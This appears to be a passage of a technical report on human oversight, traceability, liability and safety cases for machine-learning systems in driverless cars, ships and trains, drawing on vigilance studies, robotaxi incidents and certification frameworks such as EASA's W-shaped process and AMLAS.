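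A remote assistant who responds only to the car's requests can help when the model is uncertain, but a safety argument cannot rely on the assistant for failures that the model does not detect. For example, if the camera network classifies a cyclist as a shadow with high confidence, the car sends no request and the assistant never sees the scene.

For supervising several ships, IMO wants alerts grouped by ship, a way to pass some of them to another workstation and, if practicable, no more than one alert per situation. It also notes that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original approval. *Applying Human Readiness Levels in Maritime Systems*, from the classification society ABS, lists too many alarms, misplaced trust and a weaker grasp of the situation among the emerging risks of supervising autonomous ships.

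### The supervisor who must catch 99.99% of failures

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the target is at most one accident in 10 million hours. The model will fail 10,000 times in that period. If every failure that the supervisor misses leads to an accident, the supervisor may miss only one of them and must therefore catch

$$1-\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.9999,$$

or 99.99%. If only one missed failure in ten would cause an accident, 99.9% would be enough.

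By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this would require supervisors to catch 30,000 independent failures without missing one, which would take 30 million hours of operation. Testing in a simulator would be quicker, but people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

Supervision is also harder when failures are rare. Each year, someone who supervises the system for 2,000 hours will see two dangerous failures. If developers improve the model until it fails once in 100,000 hours, the supervisor needs to catch only 99% of failures, but will see one in 50 years of work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them.

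A second supervisor helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest, because two supervisors who look at the same misleading display and have only ever seen the system work are likely to miss the same failures.

### Takeover time, vigilance and automation bias

The classic experiments measured how fast people take over from a machine, how long they stay attentive and how readily they trust the machine when it is wrong. These experiments are old, but none of them showed human performance close to 99.99%.

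Takeover time runs from the moment the car asks for help until the driver starts to steer or brake. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 90 metres in that time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. At 120 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled more than 850 metres. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so the long times do not show how they would react to an imminent crash, but they do show why designers cannot plan around the average. If the car does not detect a failure, it will not ask the driver to take over.

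Research on vigilance began with wartime radar operators. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The double steps occurred dozens of times in a two-hour session, far more often than a good driving system fails.

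Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by giving students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges that showed all the information they needed. Some students also had an automated aid that pointed out most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events.

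*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to the supervising driver's job. People drove for 30 minutes on a test track in a car that steered and braked very reliably. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

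If these catch rates applied to the model that fails once in 1,000 hours, the results would be as follows:

| Share of failures caught | Average hours between accidents |
|---|---|
| 59% (students with an aid) | 2,400 |
| 72% (drivers on the test track) | 3,600 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 million |

The comparison is rough because some participants were students rather than pilots, and some of the test-track drivers may have thought that hitting a bag would do no harm. Professional crews with more time should do better. But the people in these experiments knew that researchers were watching, and they waited half an hour for a failure rather than half a year. The test-track miss rate is about 2,800 times the permitted rate, which is too large a gap to be confident that any of these differences would close it.

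### What remote assistance of driverless cars shows

Robotaxis provide the best recent evidence on oversight in service. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer queries from the driving system, which can accept or reject their advice, but they don't monitor the cars continuously.

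Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff intervene. For Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's staff questioned seven US companies in early 2026, and all seven refused to disclose this. Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on the average time agents spend on each ride. Seventy agents working round the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even with no idle time, that is less than two minutes per ride. This rules out constant remote driving but leaves open anything from a question on almost every ride to a few long interventions.

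The companies that answered reported average one-way delays between the car and the agent of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's figure is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. Delay matters less for advice to a waiting car than for remote driving, which Tesla permits at up to 10 mph. Tesla gave no delay figures. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings is formally classified as a remote operator collision.

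In an incident in Austin, Texas, an automated car acted on a person's mistake, the reverse of automation bias. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

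Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the agent's answer. A slow connection seems unlikely, because the bus was standing still with its arms extended throughout. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software after similar incidents. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that federal regulators were still examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked.

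Human oversight is also limited by how quickly staff can respond. On 20 December 2025, about 30% of San Francisco lost power and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Over 1,500 cars stalled, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

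Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day fails when every car needs help for the same reason. If 1,500 cars each asked one question at once, and 70 agents took a minute over each, the last car would wait 21 minutes. By then, many other cars would have reached another dark junction and asked again. Some of the stalled cars were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that agents who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to be moved in the right order. An approval based on the average number of requests would not account for this, so assessors should ask for a test in which a whole city's fleet requests help at once.

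### The case for keeping people in charge

Human oversight is still useful. A supervisor who catches 90% of failures reduces accidents tenfold, and few other measures do that as cheaply. But it is a mistake to assume the supervisor will catch 99.99% because the target requires it. If trials show a catch rate of 90%, developers know that the model in the example has to improve from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per million.

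People also handle situations that nobody anticipated. Waymo had reached 15 US cities by August 2026, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A person can work out that a car should not enter a flooded underpass, even if they have never seen one of that kind.

Above all, people can stop operations. Waymo's managers suspended the service during the power cut and told the cars to pull over. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that the company took its cars off freeways across the United States in November 2026, after a ban in California. Such decisions take hours or days, draw on evidence from many vehicles and do not depend on one person's reflexes, so oversight is much more credible here than in the last two seconds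 before a collision.

### Remedies

Cameras that track a driver's eyes are the most direct way to address inattention. The safety driver of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had not been watching the road. But the test-track drivers who crashed were looking straight at the object, so attention monitoring can confirm where people look but not whether they are ready to act.

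Better displays can help with that by helping people see what the system has failed to detect. If a car's screen marks every vehicle the system has recognised, a driver can notice that a stationary vehicle ahead has no mark. This works only for people who have time to compare the display with the actual situation, so it is more promising for ship crews and controllers than for drivers.

Training has to cover the system's weaknesses as well as its controls. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, includes the ability to explain the limits of automation in its competence tables for remote ship operators. Respondents to an EASA survey feared loss of skill, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Regular practice with simulated failures would counter both this and the rarity of real failures. Airport security already does something similar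 by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, which keeps staff alert and measures how many they miss.

Remote assistance needs rules as well as training. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. One useful rule would require a second agent to agree before a car acts against its own detection of a hazard. The Austin car had already stopped, so waiting a few more seconds would have had almost no downside.

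The most reliable remedy is to design the vehicle to bring itself to a safe state before asking for help, so that a slow or wrong answer causes a delay rather than a collision. Several robotaxi companies told the senator's office that their cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. The power cut showed that where a car stops also matters, because a car that halts in a traffic lane may be safe for its passengers but still block an ambulance.

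Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. This should prevent another backlog. It also moves decisions from people back to the driving system, so the company needs stronger evidence that the system handles dark junctions correctly by itself.

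## Tracing decisions to responsible people and organisations

When an automated vehicle injures someone, investigators have to establish what went wrong in the machine and who decided to put it into service in that state. Traceability means having the records to answer both questions. With technical records, investigators can trace an output, such as a late command to brake, back through the sensor data and model version to the training data and design decisions. Organisational records connect each of those decisions to the person or body that approved it.

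Technical records and approval records are of limited use without each other. Technical records might show that a model missed a cyclist because its training data contained few cyclists in the rain, but not whether anyone had noticed the gap and accepted it. Signed approvals show who approved a release, but an investigator would still have to establish whether that release caused the crash.

### What to record, and for how long

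No single rule covers both chains. The table lists what an investigator would need. The UK government is considering the 39-month retention period, and the other retention periods are suggestions.

| Link | What to record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Commands, alerts, and whether the system or a person was in control | Vehicle's recorder, then manufacturer or operator | 39 months |
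| Sensor data | Images and other inputs around an incident | Manufacturer or operator | Until investigations and claims end |
| Supervision | Who was on duty, what they saw, what they did, their training | Operator | As for outputs |
| Model version | Weights, a digital fingerprint of the file, and which vehicles ran it when | Manufacturer | Life of the last vehicle that ran it, plus the time allowed for claims |
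| Training and test data | Dataset versions, exclusions, label changes, results | Developer | As for the model version |
| Design decisions | Requirements, ODD, thresholds, known faults | Developer | As for the model version |
| Approvals | Name, role, date, evidence seen, conditions | Developer and authority | As for the model version |

The 39-month figure comes from the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain. It covers the three years that an injured person normally has to bring a claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, notes that the UN guidelines on these recorders set no retention period.

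Development records have to last much longer. If a model enters service in 2026 and the last car running it is scrapped in 2041, someone injured by that car in its final year could sue until 2044. The developer would then need 18-year-old training records.

### An invented collision

Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist at dusk in the rain and breaks her leg. The recorder shows that the automated system was driving and first commanded full braking 0.4 seconds before the impact. The brakes responded at once, which rules out a brake fault. The stored images show the cyclist in plain view for three seconds. Investigators use the model file's fingerprint to confirm that the shuttle was running version 4.2. They run the images through an exact copy of that model, which classifies the cyclist as a road sign until half a second before the crash.

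Version 4.1 recognises the cyclist in the same images. According to the dataset records, between the two versions a developer applied a new filter for duplicate images. It removed 1,800 images, including 600 of cyclists on wet roads. The filter may have caused the error, but so may random variation in training. The investigators therefore have the model retrained several times with the 600 images and several times without them. If only the networks trained without them miss the cyclist, the filter is the likely cause.

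The approval records show what people knew. The head of data had approved the filter without checking which conditions would lose images. The test report listed a rise in missed cyclists in rain from 1% to 4%, but the safety manager approved the release because the average had improved. The authority had received a summary containing only the average. The shuttle's operator had an instruction to suspend the service in heavy rain. Its duty manager opened that instruction an hour before the crash but kept the shuttles running.

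All of these people contributed, and the records allow investigators to judge each of them on what they knew at the time. If the developer had kept no dataset or release records, the investigators would have found only a model that made a mistake and a duty manager who ignored an instruction. Control rooms and vehicles log what people do during operation, often to the second, but a decision in a design meeting may go unrecorded. When development records are incomplete, blame therefore tends to fall on whoever was on duty.

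### Event recorders in automated vehicles

Many cars already have an event data recorder, which saves speed, acceleration, braking and airbag deployment for a short period around a crash. It was designed for cars with human drivers, and these data do not reveal whether a person or the software was driving. Automated vehicles therefore need a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). As the UK call for evidence describes the UN guidelines, it will probably log the time whenever:

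- the system starts or stops driving;
- a person brakes, accelerates or steers while the system is driving;
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends;
- the vehicle detects a collision.

After a safety-critical event such as a collision, the recorder must also keep sensor data, the vehicle's movements, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the system requested. Investigators can use the recorded requests to tell whether the model never requested braking or the brakes failed to respond.

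The log entries take up almost no space. A car that records 50 events a day at 100 bytes each would produce about 6 megabytes in 39 months. One camera taking ten one-megabyte images a second would produce as much in 0.6 seconds, so manufacturers have good reason to keep images only from around the time of serious events. But the vehicle must then detect those events. If an automated car brakes for an obstacle that is not there and two cars behind it collide with each other, its sensors may not register the collision, and it may discard the images that would explain the braking. Insurers have asked for data on such incidents, but the government has not yet decided whether manufacturers must share it.

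Who pays after a crash also depends on whether the log shows that the system or the person was driving. In Britain, if the system was driving and caused the crash, the insurer compensates the victims, who may include the person in the driving seat, and can then try to recover the money from the company behind the system. If the person was driving, ordinary motor insurance applies, which normally doesn't cover the driver's own injuries. Insurers want each log entry to include the car's location, which could settle disputes about whether it was inside its ODD. According to the call for evidence, they point out that German law already requires location data.

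### What aviation asks developers to record

EASA has two recording objectives. EXP-09 requires the developer to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with the user. EXP-08 adds the results of three in-flight checks: whether the inputs were within the ODD, whether the outputs were within the expected limits, and whether the system's confidence was high enough. Recording should start no later than the system does.

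EASA distinguishes three users of these data. The airline looks for unsafe use of the system in daily operations. The developer looks for drift and other departures from expected behaviour, and needs enough detail to establish the time, nature and severity of each one. Accident investigators need the sequence of inputs and outputs. They also need to know when communication between the system and the crew broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. Only accident investigation requires a crashworthy memory, which must keep its data for long periods without power, though EASA does not specify how long.

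The official investigations that EASA has in mind aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. People speak more freely to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. UK legislation on automated vehicles similarly separates inspectors, who investigate incidents without assigning blame, from a regulator that can impose penalties. A traceability system has to support both investigation and enforcement, so organisations should decide before an accident who may use which records and for what purpose.

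### Who answers for the vehicle

Legal systems differ on whether responsibility stays with a person or moves to a company when the software takes over.

| Rules | Who answers for how the vehicle moves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IMO code for cargo ships | The master, on board or ashore | Voluntary; binding version planned for 2032 |
| UK Act, person in the driving seat | A company while the system drives, the person after a handover | Not yet usable |
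| UK Act, no driver | A company for the driving, a licensed operator for problems on the journey | Not yet usable |
| German road traffic law | The vehicle's keeper for compensation, the technical supervisor for their own mistakes | In force since 2021 |
| EU rail law | The train operator and the infrastructure manager, each for their part | In force |
| Aviation, EASA Levels 1 and 2 | The pilot or controller | Existing rules, with new guidance |
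| Aviation, EASA Level 3 | Unsettled | Proposed guidance |

Shipping has changed least. Under the new MASS Code for autonomous ships, the master keeps "overall responsibility for the ship at all times", even when not on board, according to IMO. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports that the flag state must certify the remote operations centre. This certification adds an organisation to the chain of responsibility, alongside the master.

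Friedman's (2026) legal analysis, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that an advanced draft of the code contradicts itself. The draft defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems work without human assistance or interaction, yet it requires human oversight and control and a minimum safe number of personnel on board. It acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it. Friedman also finds it unclear whether people must run the remote operations centre. The ship may not count as autonomous if people have to take part, but if computers on the ship and ashore could make the decisions without them, people would no longer be at the core of the operation, where IMO says they are.

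Part of this problem is wording. An autopilot already steers a ship on its own while an officer can still switch it off, and the code could likewise define autonomy separately for each function. The harder case is a master ashore who loses the link to the ship ten minutes before a collision. The master can fairly be held responsible for sending the ship out with a poor fallback, but not for the steering during those ten minutes. A binding version of the code should make this distinction.

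Friedman also notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution as something people cause, so a spill caused by an autonomous system might fall outside the definition. This objection seems weaker, because people still choose to operate the ship, just as they do when a corroded fuel tank leaks without anyone acting at that moment.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility to companies. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or person with general responsibility for keeping it able to drive safely and legally. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The authorisation must specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, so that anyone can later establish whether it was driving at a given moment.

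If the vehicle needs a person in the driving seat, that person becomes the user-in-charge while the system drives. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, but must still be fit and licensed to drive. The protection continues briefly after a handover, covering any offence that results from a situation the system left the person in and that a careful and competent driver could not have rescued. The protection ends if the vehicle asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out, unless the vehicle then fails to deal safely with the lack of response.

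People who claim this protection in court have to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and in practice they rely on data from the recorder to do so. A missing or faulty log could therefore leave a person open to conviction for something the software did, which is a strong reason to give users a right to their own data.

These protections do not yet apply, because the government cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would receive the statement in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section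 93* (2026) records that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. The government grants these permits, but a taxi-like service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, which had not published its criteria by October, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used ordinary private hire licences instead. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. A licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The Act is meant to relieve people of this responsibility.

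Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, who can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously but must react when the vehicle reports a problem. The keeper, usually the company operating the vehicle, is liable for damage even if nobody is proved to be at fault, and must insure the supervisor as well. The supervisor is personally liable only for negligent or deliberate mistakes. The keeper must store data such as position and software version when the supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses.

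International rules make the pilot in command responsible for an aircraft whether or not the pilot is handling the controls. This still works at EASA's Levels 1 and 2, where a person directs or supervises the system. EU rail law instead makes companies responsible for safe operation, so a company is still responsible when a train has no driver.

At Level 3, which EASA is still exploring, the person aviation relies on may be absent. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) gives the example of an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm while its communications are failing and another aircraft is entering its route. Someone must decide beforehand whether the onboard system, a remote operator or air traffic control chooses what happens next. The article proposes that accountability should follow the whole decision chain, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the regulator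 who approved the operation, and that the system should record which alternatives it considered and why it chose one. The recorded alternatives would be useful evidence, but the reason the system gives may not be the actual reason for its choice.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, could reconstruct the sequence of technical events in detail from the car's data. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing. When the system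 detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before responding, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing harsh braking.

Tracing responsibility through the organisation led to several decisions by Uber. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager, so nobody had the job of examining these decisions together.

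In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road, while distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona. Prosecutors had already announced in March 2019 that they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The safety driver was the only person charged. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

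### San Francisco, 2023

The main issue in the second case was what the company told the authorities. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and then steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

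Cruise had the video within hours, but its first reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

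California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said Cruise had shown it footage only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned from another agency that the car then dragged a pedestrian. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

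The technical records in this case were good, but they did not reach the regulator because the company controlled them and nobody made sure that the authorities understood what had happened. The UK Act addresses this by making it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. A nominated individual and senior managers can also be liable. Investigators can demand documents, interview staff and, with a warrant, search premises. Regulators could depend even less on the company if they required it to upload the complete recording of every serious collision within a day, before it prepares any presentation about the collision.

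### Blame for failures that a person could not prevent

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. That part protects the people inside the car, whereas the nominal operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame for failures the operator had little control over. On this view, putting a person in charge can make an unsafe system easier to sell, because the company can blame that person when it fails. The World Economic Forum article makes the related point that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

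The Tempe crash supports the objection only in part. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so the safety driver was not blamed for failing at an impossible task. But Uber had put her alone in a car that rarely needed intervention, which is known to erode attention, and had hardly checked whether its drivers were coping. Convicting her may have been justified, but prosecuting only her is much harder to justify.

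People who favour holding one person responsible reply that somebody must have the authority and the duty to stop an unsafe operation. If responsibility is spread over a hundred engineers, each can assume that another will object. A ship's master who risks losing a licence has good reason to refuse to sail with a faulty system. The argument is convincing for decisions made with time to think, such as whether to leave port, but weak for the last seconds before a collision, when fear of punishment cannot make anyone react faster.

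Lawmakers can also hold people responsible only for what they can control, as the British protection for users-in-charge tries to do, but this is difficult when the vehicle hands control back to the driver. UN rules for automated lane keeping give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, whereas the draft rules for automated driving left the manufacturer to justify a period. Once the time to take over runs out, a British user-in-charge who has legitimately been watching a film becomes responsible again. Whether this is fair depends on whether ordinary people can take over in the time allowed. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the slowest driver took far longer than ten seconds, although the drivers were under no time pressure.

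Naming a senior person at the company moves blame closer to the decisions that created the risk. But a company could nominate a junior compliance officer who signs the forms and has no power over releases, and who would then be blamed for decisions they didn't control. An authority can check for this by asking whether the nominated person can halt the fleet without anyone else's permission, and whether they have ever delayed a release.

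Supervisors also need records that can clear them of blame. When a remote operator gives a wrong answer, an investigator can judge whether a competent person would have done better only if the log contains more than the button the operator pressed. It also needs to include the image on the screen, the delay on the link, the number of other requests waiting and the time available.

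## Combining the evidence in a safety case and a certification process

A developer applying for approval may submit data reviews, proofs, heat maps, test scores, monitor trials and signed decisions about a model. The authority has to decide from this evidence whether the vehicle may enter service. It cannot simply add up the results, because they measure different things. Developers therefore connect them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

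A German research project called safe.trAIn developed such an argument for a driverless regional train, in which software must detect obstacles on the track. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), who work for the train manufacturer Siemens, report the project's results in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. They point out that rail standards do not yet cover the development of learned models, apart from a general description of the problem in an annex to EN 50716.

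### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim, which for the train could be "The obstacle detection function is acceptably safe for driverless operation within its ODD." This claim is too broad to test directly, so developers divide it into smaller claims until a document or test result can support each one. At each division, they must argue that the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

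Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions. One branch for the train might contain:

- **Claim:** the detector finds people on the track in fog.
- **Argument:** thicker fog makes people harder to see, so a detector that copes with the thickest fog in the ODD will also cope with thinner fog.
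- **Evidence:** test results from images recorded in the thickest permitted fog.
- **Assumption:** the train measures visibility correctly and slows down or stops when the fog is too thick.

The claim here could be false even if the evidence is flawless. For example, if thin fog at sunrise scatters light into the camera, it may be harder for the detector than thick fog at noon. Reviewers therefore have to examine the reasoning as closely as the test report.

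### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and then rises through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) presents a W-shaped version for machine learning, with one V for training the model and another for installing it. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets objectives for each stage. The process was designed for aviation, but its stages suit the train equally well.

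In the requirements stage, engineers derive safety requirements for the machine-learning constituent from those for the whole vehicle, and experts review the operational design domain. A train running at 100 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 480 metres to stop, so one requirement might be to detect a person 500 metres ahead. This stage supports the claim that a detector meeting its requirements would be safe.

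**Data management.** Developers collect, label, divide and verify the data. The review results support the claim that the data match the ODD.

For learning process management, developers record the type of model, the loss function, how they will set the initial weights, and the performance and stability they expect before training begins. These records later show whether the model met its original targets or the developers changed the targets to fit the model.

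Developers record how the loss fell during training and how the model performed on the validation data. They also need evidence that they can reproduce the training.

In learning process verification, developers run the trained model on the test data and check its stability across the ODD. They also test it in adverse conditions, on inputs from outside the ODD and on inputs chosen to make it fail. The results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and this step completes the first V.

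In the model implementation stage, engineers convert the model to run on the train's computer. If they change its behaviour to save memory or time, they have to return to the learning stages.

**Inference model verification and integration.** Engineers repeat the tests on the converted model, then connect it to the real sensors. This supports the claim that the installed detector behaves like the one that passed the earlier tests.

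In **independent data and learning verification**, reviewers confirm that the earlier checks were complete. For example, they check that the test data cover the whole ODD and that developers measured performance for every pair of ODD conditions.

**Requirements verification.** Engineers use conventional methods to check the complete constituent, and then the system around it, against the original requirements.

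Decisions made partway through development can create new hazards. Suppose the training team shrinks the camera images to 640 pixels wide so that the network runs fast enough. With a 30-degree field of view, a person 500 metres away is then about four pixels tall, compared with 25 in an image 3,840 pixels wide. EASA calls the requirements that result from such decisions "derived requirements", and developers must send them back to the people responsible for the safety assessment. Otherwise, the safety team might approve a detection distance that the network can no longer achieve.

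EASA also sets out which evidence developers can reuse. If they move an approved function to a new location, they generally need new data and have to verify the model again. If they change only the onboard computer, they mainly have to repeat the implementation stages. A company that buys a trained model can rely on the supplier's documentation for several learning objectives. If the documentation is inadequate, the company must meet those objectives itself, which would be difficult without the training records. Poor documentation can therefore rule out an otherwise good model.

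### The six stages of AMLAS

The W-shaped process lists the work to be done but does not provide the argument that connects the results. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this purpose. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give argument templates for its stages, which developers complete with the details of their own system. For the train, the result might look like this:

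| Stage | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector meets the safety requirements assigned to it on this line | Sound development and safe installation are together sufficient | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the train, line and detector |
| 2. Requirements | The model's target scores express those safety requirements | A model that reaches the scores would let the train stop in time | Expert review; simulation |
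| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | They are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Checks of each property; log of how developers produced the data |
| 4. Learning | The developers made suitable choices, and the model passes their internal tests | The model type, settings and training process suit the task | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent tests, and proofs where feasible, cover what the requirements are meant to achieve | Test results; proofs; justification of the test data |
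| 6. Deployment | The installed detector still meets its safety requirements | Integration has not invalidated the earlier results | Tests of the complete train |

Stage 2 is easy to get wrong. In the stop-sign example, the car must detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues replace these limits with a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the bounding boxes, so very few false alarms could offset too many misses. They acknowledge that developers must show that meeting the target guarantees all three limits. For a train, keeping separate limits would be simpler and safer.

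Templates save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Zeller and Schnitzer object that AMLAS does not start from the specific weaknesses of AI. They cite a team that applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians. The argument became huge even with a very restricted ODD, and it remained unclear whether it was complete.

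### The argument for the driverless train

The safe.trAIn team started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and data drift. They support the safety case's top claim by arguing that the developers have dealt sufficiently with every concern. The list comes from the research literature, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend adding to it for each use because nobody can guarantee that it is complete.

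The team first adapts each concern to the train. For lack of robustness, for example, it considers fog and heavy rain, which would not matter for a vehicle inside a factory. It then writes a verifiable requirement for each concern, with a threshold if possible. Choosing the threshold often takes expert judgement, because it may be unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer want rail experts, safety engineers and AI specialists to make this choice together.

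The team identifies ways to address 17 of the 22 concerns. Reviews and documents cover concerns such as unsuitable data sources and poor design choices. Each time developers change the model, software can automatically produce much of the evidence about labels, training and robustness, although experts still have to interpret some of it. For problems that appear only in operation, the team proposes using a test track or shadow mode, in which the detector runs on an ordinary train without controlling it.

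The team dismissed concept drift as a concern because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for people, but a train must also detect objects left on the track, and new kinds of vehicle appear every few years. The operator should therefore review the assumption regularly.

The table shows how the different types of evidence could combine for such a train.

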